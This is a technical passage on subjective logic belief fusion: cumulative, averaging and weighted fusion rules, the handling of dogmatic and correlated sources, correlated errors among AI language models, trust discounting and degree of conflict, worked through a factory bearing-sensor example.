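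If both sources are dogmatic, the formula gives 0/0. The usual solution is to take the limit as both uncertainties approach zero. The result is a weighted average of the two opinions, in which source 1 has the weight u₂/(u₁ + u₂). A source with a third of the other's uncertainty has about three times the evidence, so it should get a weight of 0.75. Jøsang's earlier paper gives these weights correctly, but *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) reverses them, which would give the better-evidenced source only 0.25. The error doesn't affect the usual case, where nothing is known about the relative amounts of evidence and each of N dogmatic sources gets a weight of 1/N.

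If fusion happens in stages, each stage has to pass those weights on to the next. Otherwise, averaging two dogmatic opinions equally and then averaging the result equally with a third opinion gives the third source half the total weight instead of one-third.

With more than two sources, a different error crept in. For N sources, let Uᵢ be the product of every uncertainty except that of source i, and let U be the product of all of them. The general formula is:

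b = Σᵢ bᵢUᵢ / D

u = U / D

D = Σᵢ Uᵢ − (N − 1)·U

Jøsang, Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Multi-source fusion in subjective logic*, applied this formula whenever at least one source had some uncertainty. It works with a single dogmatic source, because the product that leaves out that source is not zero. With two dogmatic sources and a third that has u = 0.4, every product contains at least one zero, so D is zero and the formula fails. A test with only two sources cannot reveal this failure. David Köhler's work with a software implementation brought it to light.

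Van der Heijden and colleagues corrected it in 2018. In their version, the general formula applies only when every source has some uncertainty. If any opinion is dogmatic, meaning it has no uncertainty, the software discards the others and takes the weighted average of the dogmatic ones. The original authors have since put a revised paper online.

A related failure can occur even when no source is dogmatic. If 200 sources each have u = 0.01, the products are around 10⁻³⁹⁸, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Adding the counts directly gives the right answer.

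### Opinions about a single fact

The derivation so far concerns a repeatable process, such as a production line that makes faulty parts at an unknown rate. The bearing, however, is a single object that is either worn or not. Subjective logic has a variant of cumulative fusion for such cases, which are called "epistemic" because they concern knowledge of one fact. The variant adds the evidence as before, then converts as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty without changing the projected probability.

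Jøsang motivates the variant with witnesses who disagree about whether Oswald shot Kennedy. The shooting was a single event, so it has no long-run rate to estimate, as repeated coin tosses do. If all the witnesses are confident, cumulative fusion produces an opinion with low uncertainty, even though their combined testimony doesn't establish whether Oswald did it.

For a yes-or-no proposition, the largest possible uncertainty is the smaller of P/a and (1 − P)/(1 − a). Beyond that point, either belief or disbelief would have to be negative. For the fused sensors, P/a is 0.721/0.5 = 1.442 and (1 − P)/(1 − a) is 0.279/0.5 = 0.558. The new opinion is therefore:

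u = 0.558

b = 0.721 − 0.5 × 0.558 = 0.442

d = 0

In the triangle diagram, the point moves straight up from (0.651, 0.209, 0.140) until it reaches the side where disbelief is zero. The probability is still 0.721, so a user who looks only at probability would make the same decision.

This step has to come last. The maximized opinion corresponds to only 1.58 units of evidence for wear and none against, compared with the 12.33 units that the sensors supplied. If another source joins afterwards, it meets very little resistance. Van der Heijden and colleagues warn that this skews the result towards the latecomer, and the three sensors show how badly:

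| Sensor added after maximizing the other two | Projected probability |
|---|---|
| A1, vibration | 0.647 |
| A2, temperature | 0.705 |
| A3, sound | 0.802 |
| None (all three fused first) | 0.721 |

All four rows use the same evidence. The remedy is to keep the unmaximized opinion or the counts, and to repeat the maximization from there whenever new evidence arrives.

Maximization also erases the difference between evenly split evidence and missing evidence, a drawback its advocates say little about. At a base rate of 0.5, both (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) become the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1). More generally, the maximized u for a yes-or-no proposition depends only on P and a, so it adds no information for someone who already knows them. For the bearing, that would be a good reason to keep the ordinary cumulative result alongside the maximized one.

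### The critique by Dezert and colleagues

In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014), Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend subjective logic for fusion. They objected to its representation of opinions, its fusion rule and its link to Beta distributions.

Part of their complaint is that belief, disbelief and uncertainty are Shafer's quantities renamed. Jøsang had conceded this in 2001, and it does not affect whether the fused numbers are right.

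Dezert and colleagues' more technical objection is that reducing a question with several possible outcomes to a yes-or-no question can change an outcome's probability. In their example, some belief goes to single outcomes A, B and C, and some to pairs such as "A or B". Splitting each group's belief equally among its members gives A a probability of 0.30. Reducing the question to "A or not A" gives the opinion (0.10, 0.40, 0.50), whose projected probability is only 0.267 with a base rate of one third. Jøsang's later "normal" model restores 0.30 by moving some uncertainty into belief, which gives (0.15, 0.40, 0.45). Dezert and colleagues find no solid argument for that adjustment. Their alternative reduces the uncertainty according to how much the simpler question lowers entropy, a measure of randomness. It gives about (0.21, 0.51, 0.28), though they admit its practical value remains to be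 shown.

The choice of convention matters to anyone who interprets u, since it can make u 0.50, 0.45 or 0.28. However, the problem arises only when belief is assigned to groups of outcomes. If all the committed belief is assigned to single outcomes, as it is when the opinion comes from ordinary counts, merging outcomes adds their beliefs and base rates, and the probabilities agree.

A more serious criticism, from Dezert and colleagues, is that cumulative fusion treats agreement between sources the same way as conflict, which they call "totally illogical". Dempster's rule counts the product b₁b₂, where both sources favour the proposition, as belief. Cumulative fusion counts only b₁u₂ and b₂u₁, where one source favours it and the other is uncommitted. Normalization discards b₁b₂ along with the contradictory products b₁d₂ and d₁b₂.

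For two opinions of (0.8, 0, 0.2), the largest product is b₁b₂ = 0.64, which cumulative fusion does not count directly towards the fused belief. It gives a belief of (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.36 = 0.889, with u = 0.111. Dempster's rule includes the product and gives a belief of 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.96, with u = 0.04.

As in the earlier example of two witnesses, cumulative fusion adds the evidence. Each source contributes 8 supporting observations, making 16, and the resulting belief is 16/18, or 0.889. Agreement does get credit indirectly, since belief rises from 0.8 and uncertainty falls by nearly half. Dempster's result makes sense under another reading, in which each source has a 0.8 chance of being reliable and otherwise provides no information. The chance that neither provides information is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which leaves 0.96. The criticism that cumulative fusion is illogical therefore fails,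 because the rule is meant to add evidence. Jøsang makes the same general point by comparing fusion rules to safety equipment, noting that a swim vest isn't a bad swim vest just because it does badly in a car crash.

Dezert and colleagues raise two smaller points about the rule. They note that it could not combine two dogmatic opinions and that Jøsang's 2002 repair relied on a ratio of 0/0. They don't consider this very serious, because a simple average is the natural limit. They also object to fusing opinions with different base rates. Jøsang defined the base rate in 2001 by counting possibilities, so sources with different base rates must have considered different sets of possibilities, and fusing their opinions would make no sense.

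Redefining the base rate as a prior probability answers that objection, since two sources can reasonably base their priors on different maintenance records. But the formula in Jøsang's 2018 article weights each base rate by how much evidence its source has. This is hard to justify, because taking many readings of one bearing does not give a better estimate of how common wear is among bearings.

Their last charge is that successive papers linked opinions to Beta curves in incompatible ways. The effect is easy to see for the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2):

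| Version | α | β | Mean if a = 0.5 | Mean if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 + b/u | 1 + d/u | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 2003–2004 | 2a + 2b/u | 2(1 − a) + 2d/u | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| Book draft, with W = 2 | 1 + W·b/u | 1 + W·d/u | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Projected probability P | | | 0.900 | 0.810 |

Only the version from 2003–2004 matches the projected probability at both base rates. Dezert and colleagues are right that the versions conflict, although they overlook that the last two coincide when W = 2 and a = 0.5. The inconsistency does not undermine the fusion rule, although they suspect it does. In every version the evidence is a constant multiplied by b/u or d/u, and the constant cancels in fusion just as W does, so the fused belief, disbelief and uncertainty are the same under all three. Only the curve changed, along with any probability range read from it.

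### What the reply settles

Van der Heijden and colleagues reply that Jøsang's 2016 book contains one clear mapping, which resolves what they see as the main issue. With W = 2, this mapping is the same as the 2003–2004 version, and settling on it does end the inconsistency. They also cite the continued study of subjective logic at major venues as evidence that the concerns have been sufficiently resolved. This evidence is weak, since people can keep publishing on a flawed method.

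Choosing a mapping also doesn't show that it is the right one. The value W = 2 is a convention. Jøsang argues for keeping it when there are many outcomes, but his argument is a reason to avoid very large values of W, not a reason to choose 2 specifically. If W rose to 100 for a question with 100 outcomes, an outcome that occurred in all of 100 observations would still have a probability of only about 0.5, compared with 0.98 when W = 2.

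The reply does not address agreement, and a version of that objection still holds. Suppose the maintenance log contains 100 earlier bearings with today's vibration pattern, of which 80 were worn, and a separate 100 with today's sound pattern, of which 80 were also worn. Cumulative fusion pools these into 160 worn bearings and 40 unworn ones, with a projected probability of wear of 0.80. That would be correct if both sets of records estimated the same frequency, for instance if they came from two factories logging the same vibration pattern. But vibration and sound are different symptoms, and a bearing that shows both is more likely to be worn than one that shows either alone. If half of all bearings are worn, and the two symptoms occur independently among worn bearings and among unworn ones, Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, giving 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

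No choice of W closes that gap, because pooling counts of 80 per cent and 80 per cent always gives 80 per cent. Dempster's rule comes much closer here, at 0.93, but it ignores base rates, and Dezert and colleagues don't defend it either, citing their own earlier work on its conflict with Bayes' rule. For the factory, 0.721 is sound as a pooled estimate of one frequency, but neither the derivation nor the reply justifies using it as the probability that this particular bearing is worn, given three different symptoms.

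## Fusing sources whose evidence is correlated

When two sources count the same observation, cumulative fusion overstates the amount of evidence. For example, a sensor with 8 readings for bearing wear and 2 against has the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). If a second program forwards an exact copy under its own name, adding the counts gives 16 and 4, and the fused opinion is (0.727, 0.182, 0.091). The uncertainty u falls from 0.167 to 0.091, although the copy adds no new evidence. Fusing ten identical opinions would reduce it to 0.020.

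This double counting barely changes the projected probability, which rises from 0.75 to 0.773, so the error is easy to miss. It mainly distorts the uncertainty u, which the user should be able to rely on when deciding whether to wait for another reading.

*Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* (Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, 2006) gives the example of Alice asking her friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. They all say yes, but they have all read the same weather forecast, so she learns no more from all of them than she would from one.

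*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) defines double counting as adding two opinions whose underlying evidence is dependent. Sources may share observations, as Alice's friends do, or their separate observations may share a source of error, as with two sensors on one loose bracket. The second sensor takes its own readings, but they add less evidence than their counts imply. The fusion rules below were designed for shared observations and are less suited to shared errors.

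### Averaging and weighted fusion

Averaging fusion is meant for sources that have all seen the same evidence. It converts the opinions into counts, as cumulative fusion does, but divides the totals by the number of sources, N:

r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Averaging two identical opinions gives the same opinion. Jøsang and colleagues point out that observers of the same process may still report different counts, because one started later or misread some events. Averaging smooths out those differences without treating them as new evidence.

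The three factory sensors have total counts of 9.33 for wear and 3.00 against. Dividing by three gives 3.11 and 1.00, and with W = 2 the fused opinion is (0.509, 0.164, 0.327). For two sources, the formula in terms of opinions is:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

For any number of sources, the fused uncertainty u is the harmonic mean of the sources' uncertainties, so it is never lower than the lowest of them.

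Weighted fusion also averages, but each source counts in proportion to its confidence, 1 − u:

r = Σᵢ rᵢ(1 − uᵢ) / Σᵢ(1 − uᵢ)

The formula for s has the same form. The sensors' weights are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.8, so r = (0.33 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8) / 1.8 = 3.85. The count against wear stays at 1.00 because it is 1.00 for all three sensors. The fused opinion is (0.562, 0.146, 0.292).

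The two rules differ most when a source has nothing to report. Suppose a fourth sensor has lost its connection and sends a vacuous opinion:

| Rule | Three sensors | P | With the vacuous fourth | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | (0.651, 0.209, 0.140) | 0.721 | unchanged | 0.721 |
| Averaging | (0.509, 0.164, 0.327) | 0.673 | (0.459, 0.148, 0.393) | 0.656 |
| Weighted | (0.562, 0.146, 0.292) | 0.708 | unchanged | 0.708 |

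If a fourth sensor has no evidence, averaging divides the other three sensors' evidence by four instead of three. Weighted fusion gives the fourth sensor a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the result. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend weighted fusion for large, varied collections of sources, each of which is confident only in specific situations. The drawback is that each source's weight, 1 − u, depends on its own reported uncertainty, u. An evidential neural network with an inflated evidence total would already dominate an average because its counts are large, and weighting would give it slightly more influence.

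Both rules must be applied to all the opinions at once. Averaging vibration with temperature, and then the result with sound, gives the sound sensor half the total weight. The fused opinion is then (0.576, 0.141, 0.282), with P = 0.718 instead of 0.673. Jøsang and his co-authors stated in 2006 that the order made no difference, but Jøsang says in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) that it does.

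A fourth sensor that copied the sound sensor would produce the same shift, so averaging protects against double counting only if every source has been copied equally often.

### What averaging gives up

If the sources are independent, averaging discards most of their evidence. Ten independent sensors, each with 8 readings for wear and 2 against, justify an uncertainty of 0.020. Averaging leaves it at 0.167, the same as for a single sensor, no matter how many sensors are added. A user who sees that figure may wait for evidence that the system already has.

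Averaging can leave the system less certain than its most certain source. The sound sensor alone has u = 0.20, and averaging it with the other two raises u to 0.327. If the three sources' evidence is separate, u should have fallen to 0.140.

Designers therefore need a way to choose between the rules. *PaTAS* (2025), which describes a framework for assessing trust in neural networks, recommends averaging or weighted fusion for sensors of the same type in the same place, and cumulative fusion for sensors that measure in different ways, such as infrared and contact thermometers. Jøsang bases the choice on time instead, averaging observations from the same period and adding those from separate periods.

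Differences in sensor type and in time of measurement are rough guides to whether evidence is independent. If a nearby oven heats a bearing's housing, an infrared thermometer and a contact thermometer will both read high. A sensor on a loose bracket will probably make the same error this week as last week.

### Partial overlap

Many sources share only some of their evidence. If the logs show which events two sensors both recorded, the designer can delete the duplicates from one sensor's evidence and then add the two sets together. For cases where the designer knows only the size of the overlap, Jøsang and colleagues split each source's counts into a shared part and a separate part. They average the shared parts, then add the separate ones.

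Suppose sensor A has 10 readings and sensor B has 20, and 5 events appear in both logs. The dependence factor, the fraction of a sensor's readings that are shared, is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

| Part | r, for wear | s, against wear |
|---|---|---|
| A, shared half of (8, 2) | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| B, shared quarter of (14, 6) | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Average of the shared parts | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| A, separate part | 4.00 | 1.00 |
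| B, separate part | 10.50 | 4.50 |
| Average plus both separate parts | 18.25 | 6.75 |

The final counts sum to 25, the number of distinct events, and give the opinion (0.676, 0.250, 0.074). Full cumulative fusion would have given an uncertainty of u = 0.063, and full averaging would have given u = 0.118.

The arithmetic is sound, but it requires knowing how much the sources' evidence overlaps, which is hard to find out. The method also assumes that the shared readings favour wear in the same proportion as the rest, and it is defined for only two sources. Three sources can overlap in four ways, counting the overlap common to all three, and five sources can overlap in 26.

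Habib, Ries and colleagues (2012) at the Technical University of Darmstadt treat the opinions as fully dependent in *Fusion of Opinions under Uncertainty and Conflict* and offer three rules. The first is equivalent to averaging fusion, and they defend it by arguing that fusing an opinion with itself should add nothing. The second lets the user choose the weights, for example 2 for a preferred source and 1 for another, instead of taking them from 1 − u. The third also lowers the confidence of the result when the sources disagree. With equal weights, it would raise u for the three factory sensors from 0.327 to 0.417.

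Their example shows why treating all sources as dependent is risky. A customer assesses a cloud computing provider from user feedback, an expert assessment, a questionnaire filled in by the provider, and the provider's published statements. The users and experts rate the provider at 0.05 and 0.10 out of 1, while the provider's two sources give 0.90 and 0.95, with greater stated certainty. With weights of 2 for the first three sources and 1 for the published statements, the second rule gives the provider an expected score of about 0.79, because its own claims supply 88 per cent of the weighted evidence. The third rule adjusts for the conflict and lowers the score to about 0.50. Neither rule uses the fact that two of the four sources are dependent because they come from the same company.

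### Removing a known contribution

Sometimes two inputs to the final step share a complete opinion. In the factory, one program might fuse vibration with sound while another fuses temperature with sound. Adding their outputs counts the sound sensor twice and gives an uncertainty of 0.090 and a probability of 0.776.

Fission, which Jøsang introduced in 2007, undoes this by subtracting the known contribution. If C is the fused opinion and B the one to remove, what remains is:

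b = (b_C·u_B − b_B·u_C) / (u_B − u_C + u_B·u_C)

u = u_B·u_C / (u_B − u_C + u_B·u_C)

In terms of counts, this is subtraction. The total with the sound sensor counted twice is 16.33 for wear and 4.00 against. Subtracting one copy of that sensor's 7 and 1 leaves 9.33 and 3.00, which correspond to the correct result, (0.651, 0.209, 0.140).

The formula needs exact inputs, because a count can become negative if software rounds the opinions or subtracts a contribution that was never included. In the published example, removing (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) should leave (0.906, 0.031, 0.063), but the paper prints (0.93, 0.03, 0.06), which sums to 1.02 instead of 1.

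Jøsang (2009), in *Fission of Opinions in Subjective Logic*, later renamed the subtraction "unfusion" and used "fission" for splitting one opinion into two that would fuse back into the original. Splitting helps with chains of advice. In the paper's example, Alice wants to know whether David is a good mechanic. Bob and Claire both know David, and Bob also passes on what Claire thinks. Every link in the network has the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1).

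Weakening each opinion for every link it passes through and then adding all three chains of advice gives an uncertainty of 0.082, which is too low because two of the links are counted twice. Keeping only the longest chain, from Bob through Claire to David, gives 0.271 but discards good evidence. The best split in this example keeps the two direct chains and drops Bob's second-hand report, giving an uncertainty of 0.105.

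### How many independent sources are five sensors worth?

Statistics offers a simple way to think about shared errors. Suppose n estimates each have variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. Their mean then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The mean of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

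Five sensors with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 5/3, or 1.67, independent ones. If each has 8 readings for wear and 2 against, the three treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Equivalent readings | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 50 | 0.038 | 0.788 |
| Correcting for correlation | 16.7 | 0.107 | 0.768 |
| Averaging | 10 | 0.167 | 0.750 |

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of sensors would be worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

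This correction isn't one of subjective logic's fusion rules, and it strictly applies only to estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 per cent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are slightly too high here but much closer than the 3 given by adding the reports or the 1 given by counting the source once.

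The same study tested language models that had to combine such reports, with and without an instruction to count each source once. Such a rule helps only if the system was already overcounting. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the instruction in all 744 cases, which made their answers worse because they had been almost exactly right without it. GPT-6 Luna, which followed the instruction closely in only 165 cases, improved.

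### Finding dependence in practice

Subjective logic does not detect dependence between sources, so the designer has to supply that information. Two opinions of (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) look the same whether they come from twenty readings or from ten readings reported twice. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, prove that no fusion rule that uses only the sources' numerical outputs can distinguish processing one camera image repeatedly from processing two images. *Considérant la dépendance dans la théorie des fonctions de croyance* (2015) shows the same gap in the older theory of belief functions.

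Records are the best place to start looking for shared evidence. They may show that two sensors share a bracket, a power supply or a calibration, or that two classifiers share training images or a base model. Overlap is harder to trace among software agents that exchange messages, because one agent may repeat another's opinion as its own. The overlap becomes visible if each agent records its opinion before reading the others', along with an identifier for every observation it used.

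Jin and colleagues built such records into a system that decides whether a robot may hand an object to a person. The system groups outputs by the image they came from, keeps the smallest count for each outcome within a group, and adds these counts across groups. Repeating every output up to eight times changed none of the system's 720 responses for any model tested.

This is very cautious. If the three factory sensors formed one group, the smallest counts would be 0.33 for wear and 1.00 against, so the result would be the opinion of the vibration sensor, the weakest source.

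A system can score well on accuracy without having counted its evidence correctly. In four of the team's twelve tests with copied sources, counting the copies separately improved two standard scores for predicted probabilities but made the system's confidence a poorer guide to which predictions to act on.

Shared errors leave no trace in the records, so someone has to measure them on cases where the truth is known. Suppose mechanics have opened 200 bearings, and two sensors were each wrong about 40 of them. If the errors were independent, both sensors would be wrong on about 8 bearings. If both were wrong on 24, the correlation is:

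ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)) = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p₁₂ is the rate of joint errors. Two such sensors provide as much evidence as 1.33 independent ones. A factory that had opened only 20 bearings would expect two or three joint errors at this correlation and about one with no correlation. That difference is too small to rely on.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

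Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that AI models from different companies do not fail independently, although teams that fuse the outputs of several models often assume they do.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Errors overlapped more when models shared a developer or an architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even those with nothing obvious in common, which suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

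*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and were scored against the majority vote of 100 people. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent models, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, while 99.99 per cent would be expected from nine independent judges.

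Part of this overlap may be due to hard questions. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall, whereas *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of models playing the cooperative card game Hanabi, attributes most of the shared error to difficulty. The two results may be compatible, since Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and questions that are hard for models need not be hard for people. Whatever the cause, a second model that fails on the same cases adds less evidence than its opinion implies.

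Choosing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated.

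Gorbett and colleagues also showed how to prove some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

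An average correlation also does not show how often all the sources will be wrong together. Three sources that are each wrong half the time, and uncorrelated in every pair, might never all be wrong together or might all be wrong in a quarter of cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. This was about two and a half times the rate their pairwise correlations predicted, although the estimate rests on only 17 problems.

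The correlation also varies greatly with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between models from the same two families on 62 other tasks, although most of the other models tested had correlations close to 0.90 with each other. A designer who wants to fuse two models' opinions about photographs of bearings will have to measure their joint errors on such photographs.

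## Handling unreliable and conflicting sources

If an engineer knows that a vibration sensor's mounting is loose, they can weaken the sensor's opinion before fusion. When nobody knows which source is faulty, the only clue may be that the sources disagree, which is much harder to use well.

### Trust discounting

Trust discounting starts from a trust opinion about the source, (bₜ, dₜ, uₜ) with base rate aₜ, which can come from counts like any other. With W = 2, a trust opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) corresponds to 16 checks that the source passed and 2 that it failed. Discounting multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by a factor t between 0 and 1, and moves the remainder to uncertainty:

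b′ = t·b

d′ = t·d

u′ = 1 − t·(b + d)

The two common forms differ only in the choice of t. In one, which Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, describe, t is the belief in the source, bₜ. In the other, t is the projected probability that the source is reliable, bₜ + aₜ·uₜ. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, use this second form, and Vasilakes and colleagues apply it to the labels of less reliable annotators before adding them up. For the sound sensor, with that trust opinion and base rates of 0.5, the results are:

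| Form | t | Sound sensor's opinion | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1.00 | (0.700, 0.100, 0.200) | 0.800 |
| Belief in the source | 0.80 | (0.560, 0.080, 0.360) | 0.740 |
| Projected probability | 0.85 | (0.595, 0.085, 0.320) | 0.755 |

The two forms differ more when little is known about the source. In the 2015 paper's example, Alice is visiting a foreign country and asks a stranger, Bob, which restaurant the locals prefer. Her trust in Bob is vacuous, but she assumes that locals usually give good advice. If her base rate for that is 0.9, the second form keeps 90 per cent of Bob's belief and the first keeps none. The second seems right for a new sensor of a proven type. The first is safer on an open network, where a dishonest participant can return under a new name. A program described as "uncertainty-favouring" could use either form, because the 2015 paper gives that label to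 the second and earlier work gave it to the first.

Discounting scales belief by t, which leaves less than t times the original evidence. At t = 0.85, the sound sensor's 8 observations shrink to 4.25. The discounted uncertainty is also never below 1 − t, so with W = 2 a source can count for at most 2t/(1 − t) observations, or 11.3 here.

That cap is useful against sources that overstate their evidence. Discounting the earlier camera's dogmatic opinion, (0.9, 0.1, 0), at t = 0.85 gives (0.765, 0.085, 0.150). Cumulative fusion with the sensors then gives (0.761, 0.161, 0.078), so the sensors affect the result again. But the cap applies equally to a sensor with a thousand genuine readings, which would be treated as if it had only about 11.

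An engineer might set t to 0.2 for the loose vibration sensor. The sensor's opinion then becomes (0.02, 0.06, 0.92), and cumulative fusion of the three sensors' opinions gives (0.686, 0.162, 0.152). The projected probability is 0.762, close to the 0.769 from the other two sensors alone.

Jøsang and colleagues concede that discounting models lack a benchmark, because people seem to pass trust along a chain in idiosyncratic ways. The arithmetic follows from the definitions, but it doesn't show that either form of discounting is the right model of a particular source.

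### Distrust never reverses a report

Discounting can at most make an opinion vacuous, which happens at t = 0. This is right for a sensor whose output is pure noise but wrong for a source that misleads consistently, such as a sensor with swapped wires or a person who lies.

Suppose the sound sensor is right only 10 per cent of the time, so that a report of wear is good evidence that the bearing is not worn. Discounting at t = 0.1 gives (0.07, 0.01, 0.92), with a projected probability of 0.53, which still slightly favours wear.

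Subjective logic has a variant that does reverse reports, by counting distrust as support for the opposite conclusion:

b′ = bₜ·b + dₜ·d

d′ = bₜ·d + dₜ·b

u′ = uₜ + (bₜ + dₜ)·u

With trust of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the sound sensor's opinion becomes (0.15, 0.57, 0.28), and the probability of wear drops to 0.29. Reversing a source's opinion in this way makes sense only when there are good grounds to think the source is systematically wrong, and if the cause is swapped wires, it is better to fix them. If the sensor is merely broken, reversing its opinion would treat noise as evidence.

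A less obvious error is to use a source's accuracy as t. On a yes-or-no question, a source that guesses is right half the time and provides no information, yet t = 0.5 would keep half its belief. If a source works with probability t and otherwise guesses, it is right with probability t + (1 − t)/2, so t should be twice the accuracy minus 1. For an accuracy of 0.85, t is 0.70. With a base rate of 0.5, a fully confident report of wear then projects to 0.85, which matches the source's accuracy, whereas t = 0.85 would give 0.925. An accuracy of 0.10 would require t = −0.8, but t cannot be negative in a trust opinion.

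Jøsang and colleagues make this substitution in their own simulation, where trust estimates the probability that an adviser's recommendation is true.

### Measuring conflict

In 2006, Jøsang and colleagues used the cumulative rule to fuse two opposed opinions, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), where the numbers are belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The result is (0.474, 0.474, 0.053), so the uncertainty is about half that of either source. But if both sources examined the same bearing at the same moment, at least one of them is probably faulty, and the user can't tell that from the low uncertainty.

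The 2015 paper measures such disagreement with a "degree of conflict", DC, which is the product of two quantities. The first is the distance between the projected probabilities, PD. The second, CC, is high only if both sources are confident:

PD = ½ · Σₓ |P₁(x) − P₂(x)|

CC = (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

DC = PD · CC

For a yes-or-no proposition, PD is the difference between the two probabilities. The vibration and sound sensors have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.80, so PD is 0.40. CC is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, so the degree of conflict is 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.128. The degree of conflict between the two opposed opinions from 2006 is 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.567.

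Including CC is sensible, because a large distance means little when one source has hardly any evidence. However, the degree of conflict responds to differences in strength as well as in direction, which can give odd results. The temperature and sound sensors both favour wear but score 0.096, while the vibration and temperature sensors lean in opposite directions and score only 0.048.

The degree of conflict (DC) also depends on the base rate. If only one bearing in twenty is worn, the DC between the vibration and sound sensors rises from 0.128 to 0.186, although each sensor's belief, disbelief and uncertainty stay the same. A designer who sets an alarm threshold for DC has to set it again whenever the base rate changes.

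DC can differ greatly from K, the measure of conflict in Dempster's rule. Two identical opinions of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) have a DC of zero, but their K is 0.405 because each opinion is split equally between belief and disbelief. DC is better for detecting a faulty source, since two sources that report exactly the same opinion give no reason to suspect either.

Conflict can also be harmless, for instance when short samples of a random process differ by chance. Jøsang and colleagues recommend revising trust in sources that observed the same event at the same time but disagree.

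### Revising trust before fusion

Their method lowers trust in both conflicting sources and then fuses the weakened opinions. For the vibration and sound sensors it works as follows:

1. Discount each opinion by the current trust in its source. If the engineer starts with full trust in both sensors, (1, 0, 0), the opinions stay as they are.
2. Calculate the degree of conflict, here 0.128.
3. Compare the uncertainties: UD = (u₁ − u₃)/(u₁ + u₃) = 0.40/0.80 = 0.50.
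4. Divide the revision between the sources. The vibration sensor's share is (1 + UD)/2 = 0.75, and the sound sensor's is (1 − UD)/2 = 0.25.
5. Multiply each source's trust and uncertainty by 1 − share × DC, and move the remainder to distrust. Trust in the vibration sensor becomes (0.904, 0.096, 0), and trust in the sound sensor becomes (0.968, 0.032, 0).
6. Discount the original opinions by the revised trust, then fuse them.

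The paper uses averaging fusion, which gives (0.524, 0.142, 0.333) and a projected probability of 0.691. Without revision, the result would be (0.550, 0.150, 0.300) with a projected probability of 0.700, so revision makes little difference when the conflict is this mild.

Trust revision matters much more for the two opposed opinions from 2006. Trust in each source drops from full to 0.717, and cumulative fusion then gives a belief of 0.392, a disbelief of 0.392 and an uncertainty of 0.216. That uncertainty is four times what it was without revision, which is a better warning to a user.

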